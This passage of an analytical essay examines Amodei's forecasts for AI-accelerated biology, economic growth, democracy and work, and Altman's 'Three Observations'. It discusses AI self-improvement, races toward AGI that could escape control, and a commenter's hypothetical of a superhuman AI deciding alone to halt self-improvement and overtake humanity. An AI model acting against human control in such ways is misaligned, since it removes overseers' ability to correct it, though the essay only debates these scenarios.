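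COVID was a favorable case for a fast trial because infections show up within days and the pandemic supplied plenty of them to count. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials in general would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. The genomics researcher Ruxandra Teslo replied in early 2026, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that share. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to take its course.

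Her test case is osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones brittle. A rat model predicts human responses so well that 83.7% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Despite these good predictions, the trials are slow. They typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

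This is strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't shorten trials, but weaker evidence against Amodei's essay, which relies on larger effects as well as more frequent success. Suppose one untreated patient in 50 breaks a bone each year, and a new drug prevents every fracture. In a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 20 untreated people and no treated people would have a fracture, which is a convincing result. Real trials compare a new drug with existing treatments, which already prevent some fractures, so even a perfect drug would show a smaller difference. Researchers would also need longer to learn whether the protection lasts.

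Aging is much harder to fit into Amodei's timeline, because even a treatment that works perfectly may take decades to show the outcome that matters. He partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it. He hopes for reliable biological markers of aging that would let trials finish sooner. Teslo also wants such substitute measures, but says that qualifying one for osteoporosis, bone density, took 12 years because of scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process, not a lack of scientific ability.

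Teslo adds that the problem is circular, because AI needs data from people to predict how drugs will behave in them, and that data comes from trials. "The loop is only as fast as its slowest component", she writes. She suggests copying Australia, where most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the regulator. According to informal interviews with industry leaders, sites there start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Amodei has since called for approval reform as well, but Transformer reports that Teslo emphasizes more and faster early trials, while he emphasizes making trials less demanding.

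Others also see trials as the main obstacle but disagree about the remedy. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports Teslo's view that policy changes would probably help more than technology, but it also describes founders who are trying to solve the problem with technology. One of their companies, Formation Bio, uses AI to speed up the trials themselves, according to Perrigo (2026) in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*. If such companies succeed, a system far less capable than powerful AI could remove some of the delay before Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin.

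### The arithmetic of a tenfold speed-up

Amodei doesn't provide a formula, but one from computing makes his claim easier to test. Amdahl's law gives the total speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster. If a share *s* of the original time can't be sped up at all, and the rest runs *k* times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the essay. The table uses the lowest and highest speeds in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, along with an AI that takes no time.

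| Share that can't be sped up | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 9% | 5.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With *k* at 100, a tenfold speed-up requires *s* to be about 9% or less. For a drug that now takes ten years to develop, that allows about 11 months of waiting and about one month for everything else. A year-long trial alone would slightly exceed the allowance for waiting. If five of the ten years can't be shortened, the speed-up can't exceed twofold, however intelligent the AI is. With *k* at 10, a single project can become ten times faster only if *s* is zero.

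Amodei means that biology as a whole would advance ten times as fast, which it can do by running more projects at once. His forecast would look hopeless if he meant that each drug would arrive ten times sooner. Suppose biologists start 10 one-year projects every year, and AI lets them start 100 without making any of them shorter. In the first year, only the 10 projects already under way finish. In each of the next nine years 100 finish, which makes 910 in a decade, or 91 years of output at the old rate. A patient waiting for one particular drug gains nothing, because it still takes a year. With five-year projects, the decade produces 55 years of output, and with ten-year projects, only 10.

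The same example explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold speed-up. His reason is that experiments and hardware have an unavoidable delay, and that scientists must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. To get 100 years of progress in one, nearly everything would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes. In the example, none of the new one-year projects would have finished before the year was over, however many AI had started. Over ten years, starting about 111 times as many projects would be enough for 1,000 years of progress.

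Running projects in parallel also has limits. Ten times as many trials need ten times as many patients, unless each trial becomes smaller. Ten times as many experiments need more laboratories, animals and technicians, which Amodei's geniuses can direct but can't quickly replace. Discoveries that depend on earlier ones can't be made in parallel, so a chain of ten that each take a year fills the whole decade, however many copies of the AI are available. Amodei's forecast therefore depends heavily on his statement that many, "perhaps most", major discoveries are independent. He cites little support for this beyond his experience as a biologist.

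Zvi thinks Amodei is too cautious here. He argues that a very rich society that badly wanted the results could trade some efficiency for speed, run experiments in parallel and design alternatives that avoid ethical and regulatory restrictions. In the formula, he expects intelligence to reduce *s* as well as raise *k*. Trefethen and Dattani, who discuss drug development on their podcast *Hard Drugs*, put more weight on the remaining limits in biology, data and economics. Some of those limits arise outside the laboratory, because a company also has to make and deliver a drug after discovering it.

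### Footnote 10 and AI that keeps improving

The million Nobel-level researchers in Amodei's estimate would also know how to build AI. In his tenth footnote, he says that powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it can achieve, and that those factors matter most to the speed of science outside AI.

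Under Amdahl's law, if *s*, the share of the work that AI can't speed up, stays at 9%, then raising *k*, the speed-up of the rest, from 100 to 10,000 lifts the total speed-up only from about 10 to about 11. A vastly smarter AI would hardly matter. But Amodei writes in the main text that intelligence increasingly finds ways around the other factors, which means that *s* falls. If the smarter AI also cut *s* from 9% to 1%, the total speed-up would rise to about 99. Amodei attached the footnote to the sentence that describes this process, but the footnote doesn't mention it.

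He could reply that getting around obstacles also gets harder, and that the last 1% may be the hardest. That is possible, but under diminishing returns the total can still grow very large, even though each addition helps less than the one before.

The best-known form of the objection came from the newsletter writer Zvi. He wrote that he would find it very surprising if the world had five or more years of powerful AI with an otherwise normal economy while "AI capabilities stay in that range". He thought Amodei's essay made sense only if the AI is "only barely powerful" and doesn't rapidly become more so. He repeated the point in 2026 in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that a country of geniuses would quickly improve its own successors and solve robotics, so describing a steady state lasting for years was "mostly asking a wrong question".

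Taken literally, the charge is wrong, since the footnote says that AI will keep getting smarter. But the predictions make little use of the extra intelligence. Amodei measures progress by what human biologists would have achieved unaided in the next 50 to 100 years, which leaves out anything they would not have found by then. This is a sensible way to make a forecast concrete, but it may well produce an underestimate. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do once the biggest risks were dealt with.

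A later LessWrong post, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, argues that Amodei doubts intelligence far above the human level would add much. One commenter responds that people differ enormously in ability although they all think with three pounds of tissue on about 20 watts, so the point of diminishing returns is probably far above any human. The same commenter argues that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so experiments beyond those that established them mostly save computation. Others reply that the laws don't specify the starting point, so someone who knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is. Biology consists largely of such facts, which supports Amodei's case. But nobody knows how many experiments a far better scientist would need to learn them, and the number human scientists need is a poor guide.

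Amodei himself gave two reasons for expecting limits in an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, which a commenter quotes. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses, because at some point you just have to try things. Later he said that AI with no need to care about people might go off to Mars and build automated factories, but that it could improve human society only at a certain maximum rate if people wanted this done "in a human and humane way".

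In another footnote, Amodei responds to readers who find his forecast tame by saying that its pace is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence. The commentator Matthew Barnett objected that what society can absorb is irrelevant to what will happen. Zvi added that competition could push people to deploy AI faster than society can adapt, even if society would prefer to go slower. If restraint helps keep progress to a century in a decade, somebody has to exercise it, and Amodei doesn't say who in his footnote on self-improvement.

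A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *On The Adolescence of Technology* suggested that an AI robustly smarter than people would see the danger of building something much smarter than itself, and might ban further self-improvement until it had solved the alignment problem. The commenter still expected the AI to overtake humanity quickly in other ways, so such a ban wouldn't restore the stable world that Amodei describes.

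There is better support for his claim that AI won't improve itself without limit overnight. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from the research organization Forethought, finds that growth toward infinity in a finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly toward zero, but training a model or building a chip takes time. The study also describes growth that is faster than exponential without becoming infinite, which would be enough to surpass Nobel-level AI within a few years.

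Anthropic's researchers returned to the problem in 2026. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude was already speeding up their work and could come to design its own successors. The pace of AI development would then depend only on the supply of computing power and how quickly more efficient algorithms were found. Scientific American covered the claims under the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The researchers apply Amdahl's law even to full self-improvement, and have already seen it in their own work, where human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the code. More intelligence, they say, "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Yet they also think that self-improving AI could quickly bring many of the benefits in Amodei's essay "in some domains", though they say they lack good intuitions for what such a world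 would look like. This position is more cautious than footnote 10, because it keeps the limits on medicine without assuming that they will slow change everywhere else.

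## October 2024: what Amodei expects of economies, democracy and work

Amodei becomes steadily less sure of his predictions as he moves from medicine to economies, democracy and work. He calls the compressed century of medicine his "basic prediction". He is "optimistic" about getting the resulting cures to poor countries quickly, and "hopeful, though not confident" about making those countries rich. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy. He says he is brief about work because he lacks clear answers, though he isn't necessarily more pessimistic about it than about the other topics.

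His framework explains most of the decline in his confidence. Intelligence helps a great deal with invention, but an economy depends on what millions of people are willing to do, which even a very clever planner would struggle to predict. Politics has the added problem that opponents can use AI too. So it is fair to call his views on cancer predictions, but not his figure for growth in Africa, which he calls a dream.

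### The 20% dream scenario

Amodei begins with the gap in GDP per head between sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000, and the United States, at about $75,000. He cites East Asia as a precedent for closing it. Several economies there grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and officials got a few large decisions right, such as building up export industries. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better, which would produce growth of 10% a year. Technology that spreads more or less by itself, including better health, cheaper energy and transport drones, would add another 10%, for a total of 20% a year. He says this is "not what happens by default".

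He writes that growth at that rate would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in 5 to 10 years. China's figure was $12,951 in 2023, according to World Bank data published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China*, 2025).

In the first row below, the 20% is growth per head. In the other two, it is growth of the whole economy, which is what Amodei wrote, with assumed population growth of 2.5% a year. The actual rate in 2024 was 2.44%, according to FRED's *Population Growth* (2025). The last row starts from the region's 2024 income in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita* (2025).

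| Starting GDP per head | Population growth | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | none | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| $2,000 | 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| $1,533 | 2.5% a year | $3,400 | $7,400 |

Amodei's claim roughly holds after ten years if one ignores population growth, and falls about a quarter short if one doesn't. It fails badly at five years, since getting from $2,000 to China's level that fast would take growth of about 45% a year. From the 2024 figure, the region would need nearly 14 years to reach China's income of that year. (These are current dollars, so weaker African currencies lower the starting point even when output is growing.)

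He also says that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the present American level, which is harder to reach. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by about 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 per head, nearly as rich as China, to reach the American figure of $75,000. A country that started at $5,000 would reach $31,000, an astonishing achievement but still well under half the American figure.

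China took 15 years, from 2006 to 2021, to raise its GDP per head from $2,129 to $12,887, and inflation and a rising currency helped. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, points out that ten years of 20% growth per head equals about 90 years at the 2% typical of the 20th century. So the dream scenario compresses economic growth about as much as Amodei expects AI to compress progress in biology, even though he expects intelligence to help less with economic growth. Poor countries can grow faster by copying existing technology. But Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls 30% a year unprecedented even for countries that are catching up quickly, and nothing in Amodei's East Asian examples suggests that 20% has much more precedent.

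Some AI forecasters find his numbers too low. Matthew Barnett singled out his statements about economic growth as "tame", meaning probably inaccurate. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains that Ajeya Cotra had earlier defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year. Amodei's dream for the poorest countries is 20%, the bottom of that range. He starts from what governments have managed before, while people who expect AI to run factories and design better robots start from what a much larger workforce could produce.

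Sub-Saharan Africa's starting point is discouraging. The World Bank forecast growth of 3.5% in 2025 and 4.3% in 2026 and 2027, as quoted by Human Progress, which is between 1% and 2% per head after population growth. The bank's *Economic Growth Is Speeding Up in Africa but Uncertainty Clouds Outlook* (2025) forecast that real income per head in 2025 would be about 2% below its 2015 peak. Andrew Dabalen, the bank's chief economist for Africa, blamed poorly working markets and institutions for part of the shortage of good jobs.

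Amodei cites cell phones as a technology that spread across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, without charity. In *The AI Development Fallacy*, Schram (2024) uses nearly the same example in reply, agreeing that phones and internet access reached remote places at unprecedented speed but arguing that the record of poor countries leaping ahead through technology doesn't support Amodei's hopes. The World Bank's figures partly support Schram, because phones kept spreading during a decade in which average income did not grow. Phones may well have improved people's lives or kept incomes from falling further, but the spread of a useful device is not enough to produce growth of 10% a year.

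Amodei himself raises a problem with the other half of the 20%, better economic decisions. He doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", which is whether a central planner could allocate goods as well as a market does. He compares an economy to a chaotic system that people have to manage mostly from the bottom up. (The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told him that companies such as Walmart and Uber may already know consumers better than any decentralized process could.) He also thinks that governments neither will nor should hand their economic policy to such a planner. An AI that advises on a few large decisions is a more modest idea and is compatible with these views. But a minister would still have to take its advice, and bad economic policy often survives because it benefits somebody powerful.

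### Cures, corruption and people who opt out

Amodei is more confident about health. He guesses that a good fraction of AI's medical benefits, "maybe 50%", could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He writes that a good goal would be for the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than the developed world is today. He doesn't say how he would measure that share of the benefits. He also expects AI to make the discoveries during the same period, so a drug that arrives in the eighth year would have only two years to reach a village clinic. His guess is most plausible if many of the important cures come early.

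His evidence is the campaigns against smallpox, polio and guinea worm. The smallpox campaign supports his case, since about ten years of intensive vaccination eradicated the disease in the 1970s, although the vaccine had existed since 1796. The global polio campaign began in 1988 and had not finished when he wrote. AI could help to plan such campaigns, and Amodei hopes it will also produce treatments that are easier to deliver. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose needs far less organization than drugs that patients must take every time they fall ill. Releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease would be better still, as would wiping mosquitoes out with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. Either would take one or a few central actions instead of individual treatment for millions of people.

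Amodei briefly describes a vicious circle in which corruption causes poverty and poverty causes more corruption, and says that any development plan has to take this into account. He doesn't explain how AI would break the circle, beyond suggesting that some projects might get around human obstacles. His mosquitoes are a good example, because officials have little to steal once they are released, whereas a road or a power grid offers many more opportunities for theft.

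He also worries about people who refuse AI's benefits, as some refuse vaccines. If the people who make the worst decisions reject tools that would help them decide better, they could fall ever further behind and become a "dystopian underclass". He thinks it would be wrong to coerce them. He hopes that public understanding of science will improve and that people will eventually adopt useful technology, whatever they say about it. He notes that individuals tend to accept new medicines and gadgets, while technologies whose adoption stalls, such as nuclear power, usually depend on a collective political decision.

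That distinction is plausible, but it creates difficulties for his other proposals. Appointing an AI finance minister and releasing gene-drive mosquitoes are both collective decisions. Releasing the mosquitoes solves the problem of people opting out by taking away that choice, which is hard to reconcile with his objection to coercion.

Zvi is less troubled by refusal, which he sees as mostly the refuser's loss. That is true of a baldness drug but not of a vaccine, because unvaccinated people can infect others. He also rejects the emphasis on catching up, because he cares about how well poor people live, not how far behind they are. In his view, a world with powerful AI under human control would have more than enough for everybody, and any remaining poverty would be a choice. Amodei also considers differences within rich countries, where he expects voters to demand access to life-extending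 treatments and markets to lower their prices. He treats wealth inequality as a separate and harder problem.

### Democracy and the coalition strategy

Amodei gives a short and rather gloomy forecast for democracy, then a much longer account of what he would like to happen. He thinks AI has no built-in tendency to promote democracy or peace. It can help both sides in a conflict and will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which dictators need. He recalls that people at the start of the 20th century thought they had left war behind, and that American officials later expected trade to liberalize China. The triumph of liberal democracy, he writes, is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

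He therefore proposes that democracies form a coalition and get powerful AI first. They would secure the supply chain, scale up their AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. Even a temporary lead would give them military superiority. They would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" program offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. More and more countries would accept, until the remaining adversaries were better off joining than competing. Amodei calls this the "entente strategy", after the title of a paper then forthcoming from RAND, an American policy research organization. At best it would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won.

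He defends the plan mainly by arguing that the alternative is worse. Somebody will have powerful AI first, and he finds authoritarian rule backed by it "too terrible to contemplate". If dictators could watch everyone and no longer needed loyal soldiers, their subjects might never get rid of them. The idea of a democratic lead also had support outside the AI companies. In December 2024, the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against The AI Dark Arts* urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI, starting with defense.

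Within weeks, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argues that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety to get ahead. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks it is more likely to end in an "eternal 1984" under a non-human Big Brother.

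Amodei might reply that his essay assumes people succeed in controlling AI, as he says at the start. That would defend his predictions about medicine but not advice to scale quickly, because the speed of the race affects whether researchers solve the control problem in time. A commenter on Tegmark's essay identified a more basic disagreement, about whether people should fear loss of control more than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and guessed that he might put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing makes sense on those numbers as long as it lowers the risk of authoritarianism by more than it raises the risk of catastrophe. But there is no benefit to being first if Tegmark is right that the winner will probably lose control.

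Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each set safety standards for AI in their own interest, as they already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular goals, but would have to give numerical evidence of safety before developing AGI. He believes tools could deliver nearly all the benefits people want. The plan's weak point is each government's incentive to comply. A government has selfish reasons to ban an unsafe drug whatever its rival does, but it will give up AGI only if it believes AGI would escape its control. A leader who thinks engineers can control AGI therefore has a strong incentive to cheat.

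Other critics focused on how China's rulers would react. Haydn Belfield, in a response that Zvi collected, said they might respond with cyberattacks, sanctions or blockades, especially if the coalition openly meant to make their inferiority permanent. The offer of shared benefits is supposed to prevent this, but the small group that decides whether to accept it would lose power, while the cheap medicine and faster growth would go to the Chinese people. Any bargain would have to leave those leaders reasonably safe, and Amodei doesn't discuss how it could do so while promoting democracy.

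Two later RAND papers are more cautious and emphasize stability among rival powers, where Amodei emphasizes a lead for democracies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, and presents its plan as neither a way to win the race nor a way to slow it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will get the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers stay at peace long enough to arrange it.

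### Would courts and parliaments stay recognizable?

If democracies do lead, Amodei thinks AI may favor democracy everywhere after all. Democratic governments could use AI to counter propaganda and provide information that dictators can't block. Healthier, happier and better educated people also tend to be less attracted to authoritarian leaders. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. The political writer T. Greer questioned the assumption that people with access to the truth will choose liberal democracy, pointing out that liberals lose free elections in much of the world. Amodei expects only a gradual shift toward democracy and a long fight to achieve it.

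Amodei hopes AI will make courts in democracies fairer. The law relies on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which biased people have to interpret. Ordinary software can't interpret them, but AI could make fuzzy judgments in a repeatable way, and researchers could inspect it for hidden bias more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a judge. He would have AI assist judges, not replace them. Other systems could monitor police for rights violations, help citizens find common ground, or help ensure that people receive all the public services they are legally entitled to. He admits that these ideas are vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

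Amodei's October 2024 essay describes a future that still has judges, constitutions, elections and even the office that issues driving licenses. He mostly assumes that these institutions continue so that he can describe how they might improve, which is reasonable in an essay about things going right. But he gives no argument that they will survive powerful AI, and his actual forecast is that democracy may well lose. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the essay as a prediction that democratic institutions will come through largely unchanged. In January 2026, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he called it "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough for such power.

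Even the improvements might change institutions more than Amodei suggests. Zvi argues that present laws work partly because nobody enforces them completely. People have limited time, fear vague consequences, and overlook each other's small violations. If an AI caught every driver who slightly exceeded a speed limit, as most do, the same law would become much harsher, and voters would probably want to rewrite it. If every tax rule and building code were enforced this way, legislators would have to rethink a large part of the law just to keep life as it was. Zvi also finds it odd to debate whether the future will be democratic without saying who controls the AI and how, since that may determine whether democracy survives.

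### Work, meaning and the end of the present economy

Amodei treats how people will find meaning and how they will make a living as separate questions. He is fairly relaxed about meaning, since few people are the best in the world at anything and it doesn't seem to bother them. He enjoys video games, swimming and talking to friends, none of which produces economic value, and he doesn't mind that somebody else can bike up a mountain faster. He believes that meaning comes mostly from relationships. People who want a sense of achievement could still spend years on a difficult project, as they do now when they try to start a company or become a Hollywood actor.

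Zvi points out that people still love chess decades after computers became unbeatable, which supports Amodei's view. But Zvi suspects that activities like this need some purpose beyond themselves, and that without it the rest will "ring hollow". Amodei's examples don't quite answer that worry. A founder hopes to make something that customers need, and an actor wants an audience, so both would lose part of their reason for trying if AI did it better and nobody needed them. Amodei is also describing weekends away from his own extremely important job. Retired people would be a better test, and many of them are happy, although most can look back on a working life.

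Amodei worries more about how people will make a living. In the short term he relies on comparative advantage, which means that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specializing in what they are relatively best at. If AI does 90% of a job, he argues, the worker becomes far more productive at the remaining 10%, which grows to fill the working day and creates new jobs around it. For example, an accountant whose week of work shrinks to half a day can serve ten times as many clients. But demand for accounting would have to grow tenfold to keep every accountant busy. If it only doubles, four out of five will have to find something else to do. Amodei expects the new tasks to employ almost everyone, but he doesn't estimate how fast demand would grow.

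Comparative advantage can protect workers even when AI is better at everything, provided that AI is scarce. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can do either $1,000 worth of drug research or five hours' worth of human bookkeeping. Using it for bookkeeping would be a waste, so the human bookkeeper keeps her job. But once companies can buy as many hours of AI as they like for a dollar each, nobody will pay her more than 20 cents an hour, which she couldn't live on even if she still gained from trade in the economist's sense.

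Amodei thinks people will keep an advantage in physical work for some time, and that the human economy may make sense even "a little past" the arrival of powerful AI. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and so widely effective that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". Zvi agrees, calls long-run appeals to comparative advantage "pure cope", and guesses that comparative advantage will stop helping workers rather quickly. The economist Anton Korinek said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI could make people much richer while reducing the role of labor.

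This is the essay's clearest statement that the future will break with the past, and it goes well beyond Altman's remark a month earlier that most jobs would change slowly. Amodei only sketches what might come next. A universal basic income would probably be a small part of the answer. AI systems might run their own capitalist economy and give people resources based on some judgment of what deserves a reward. Or people might earn "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a science fiction novel. He takes comfort from earlier changes, such as from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry. But those took generations or longer, and many people who lived through them became poorer or less free.

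### How much change society can absorb

Amodei's second footnote, which is relevant to all of these subjects, is about how much change society can absorb without "extreme turbulence". He tells readers who find the pace he describes tame to "touch grass", internet slang for going outside and meeting ordinary people. He adds that tameness is good for society because people can handle only so much change at once.

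Amodei offers no evidence for the limit and doesn't define turbulence. In the exchange that Zvi reproduces, one reader answered Barnett's objection to the footnote by saying that the essay describes a good future and doesn't predict one. But Amodei attached the footnote to the sentence in which he calls his claims predictions. Zvi reads Amodei as predicting how fast things could go, without clearly separating this from how fast they should go.

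Some of the history in the essay suggests that people can adapt to a lot of change. East Asian societies lived through decades of growth at about 10% a year and remained functioning countries, though several were dictatorships for much of that time. The essay's dream scenario would double that rate. A new cancer drug requires little adjustment from anyone except doctors and pension funds, but the end of paid work would require a new way of distributing nearly everything. Amodei estimates the pace of each change separately, but people would have to absorb all of them in the same few years, so any limit on how much change they can absorb would apply to the total.

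The limit also conflicts with his openness to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is ten times the pace he considers close to the maximum. A four-year presidential term would contain at least 40 years of medical progress at the slower pace and at least 400 at the faster one, at which treatments would become obsolete before a legislature could regulate them.

Society's limit might act as a brake. Frightened voters might block new technology, or patients might refuse it, and progress would slow to a pace people could manage. The limit would then be one more human constraint of the kind Amodei already lists. But if competing companies and governments push ahead anyway, the turbulence arrives, and it becomes much less safe to assume that courts and elections will keep working. Slowing down deliberately would also do harm. When the interviewer John Collison suggested in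 *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) that the biggest risk might be too little AI, Amodei answered that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

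## February 2025: Altman's "Three Observations" and daily life in the short run

Amodei guessed in October 2024 that society can absorb only so much change at once. Altman addressed the same problem in "Reflections", posted on 5 January 2025, where he wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it step by step, "giving society time to adapt and co-evolve with the technology". Five weeks later, in "Three Observations", he gave society's need for time to adapt as a reason for launching products "early and often".

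### Gradual release and time to adapt

"Reflections" is mostly a memoir of OpenAI's first nine years and argues for gradual release in only a few sentences. OpenAI made the case more fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. It said gradual release would let people, lawmakers and institutions see for themselves what AI could do, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its release plans if the harms began to outweigh the benefits, and that developers might have to slow down to give society enough time to adapt, even if no technical problem required it. Altman mentions neither condition in "Reflections", where he also says that OpenAI now knows how to build AGI and is starting to aim for superintelligence.

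Releasing AI systems more often doesn't slow the pace of change. Suppose a company's AI improves by twelve units a year. The company can release all twelve each December or one each month. Monthly releases make each shock smaller and give people valuable early warning. Without ChatGPT, governments might have started thinking about AI much later. But society still has to absorb twelve units a year either way. Altman's argument works only if people can learn something from one system and act on it before the lesson is out of date.

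By 2026 that was difficult. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reported that the model came six weeks after GPT-5.4. At that rate, a legislature that takes two years to pass a law would see about 17 new models before it finished. Many updates are small, so the count exaggerates the change, but Altman has also complained about the pace. In December 2025 he told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that the rate of change worried him, and he said "you could imagine us getting that wrong" about giving people time to adapt (Fortune, 2025). He later asked how anyone could run a company on an annual or quarterly cycle when the world changes every month or two (Commonwealth Bank, *We try to think out loud*, 2026).

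OpenAI's critics had already raised the question of speed in March 2025, when the company published *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI explained that it no longer saw AGI as a single moment but as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, replied in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that this was confusing about how fast OpenAI expected progress to be. The complaint is fair, because continuous progress can still accelerate until nobody can control it.

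Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that the post set a burden of proof that favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The post discussed GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse. In the version Zvi quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI associated that decision with caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. The company's page now uses the milder word "outsized".

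Altman still defended gradual release in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), calling it one of the company's best decisions and saying it had become the industry standard. Gradual release is better than developing AI in secret and surprising everyone at the end, but it doesn't guarantee enough time. Altman has since brought back something like the 2023 conditions. In *Our principles* (2026), he writes that co-evolution "requires time" and expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. That summer, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the United States, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

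### The three observations as formulas

The observations that give *Three Observations* its title concern the economics of AI. Altman states them in words, but they translate easily into symbols:

1. Intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources: *I* ≈ *a* × log *R*. *R* stands for the computing power and data used to train and run a model, and *a* is a constant.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months: *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 10^(−*t*). *C*₀ is the cost today and *t* is the number of years from now.
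3. Value to society grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises: each equal step in *I* multiplies the value *V* by more than the step before.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each further gain in intelligence costs much more than the last. If going from $100 million to $1 billion raises a model's intelligence by one unit, the next unit takes $10 billion, and the one after that $100 billion. Altman presents this as good news, because gains have stayed predictable over many orders of magnitude and nothing has yet stopped them. But he gives no unit for intelligence, and the research he relies on mostly measures how well a model predicts text.

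Altman compares the falling cost of AI with Moore's Law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. That is about 1.6 times a year, while he says the cost of AI falls tenfold a year. Over a decade, Moore's Law would make computing about 100 times cheaper, and Altman's rule would make AI 10 billion times cheaper.

His example shows prices falling even faster than his rule does. He says the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is roughly 28-fold a year over about 18 months. But GPT-4o's list price at launch was between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's, so the figure probably refers to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released that July. Token prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a task, because models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens. A task can therefore become more expensive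 while tokens get cheaper.

The tenfold rule may explain one of the essay's strangest forecasts, that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. If a person in 2025 can afford an AI worth one human mind, then after ten years of tenfold price cuts the same money would buy 10 billion of them, slightly more than the number of people alive. Altman doesn't give this calculation, and it assumes that the price keeps falling at the same rate for a decade. It also ignores the need to build and power enough computers if all 8 billion people wanted 8 billion minds each. Seven months later, in the post "Abundant Intelligence", Altman wrote that a shortage of computing power might force a choice between curing cancer and tutoring every student on earth.

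### Does value grow faster than spending?

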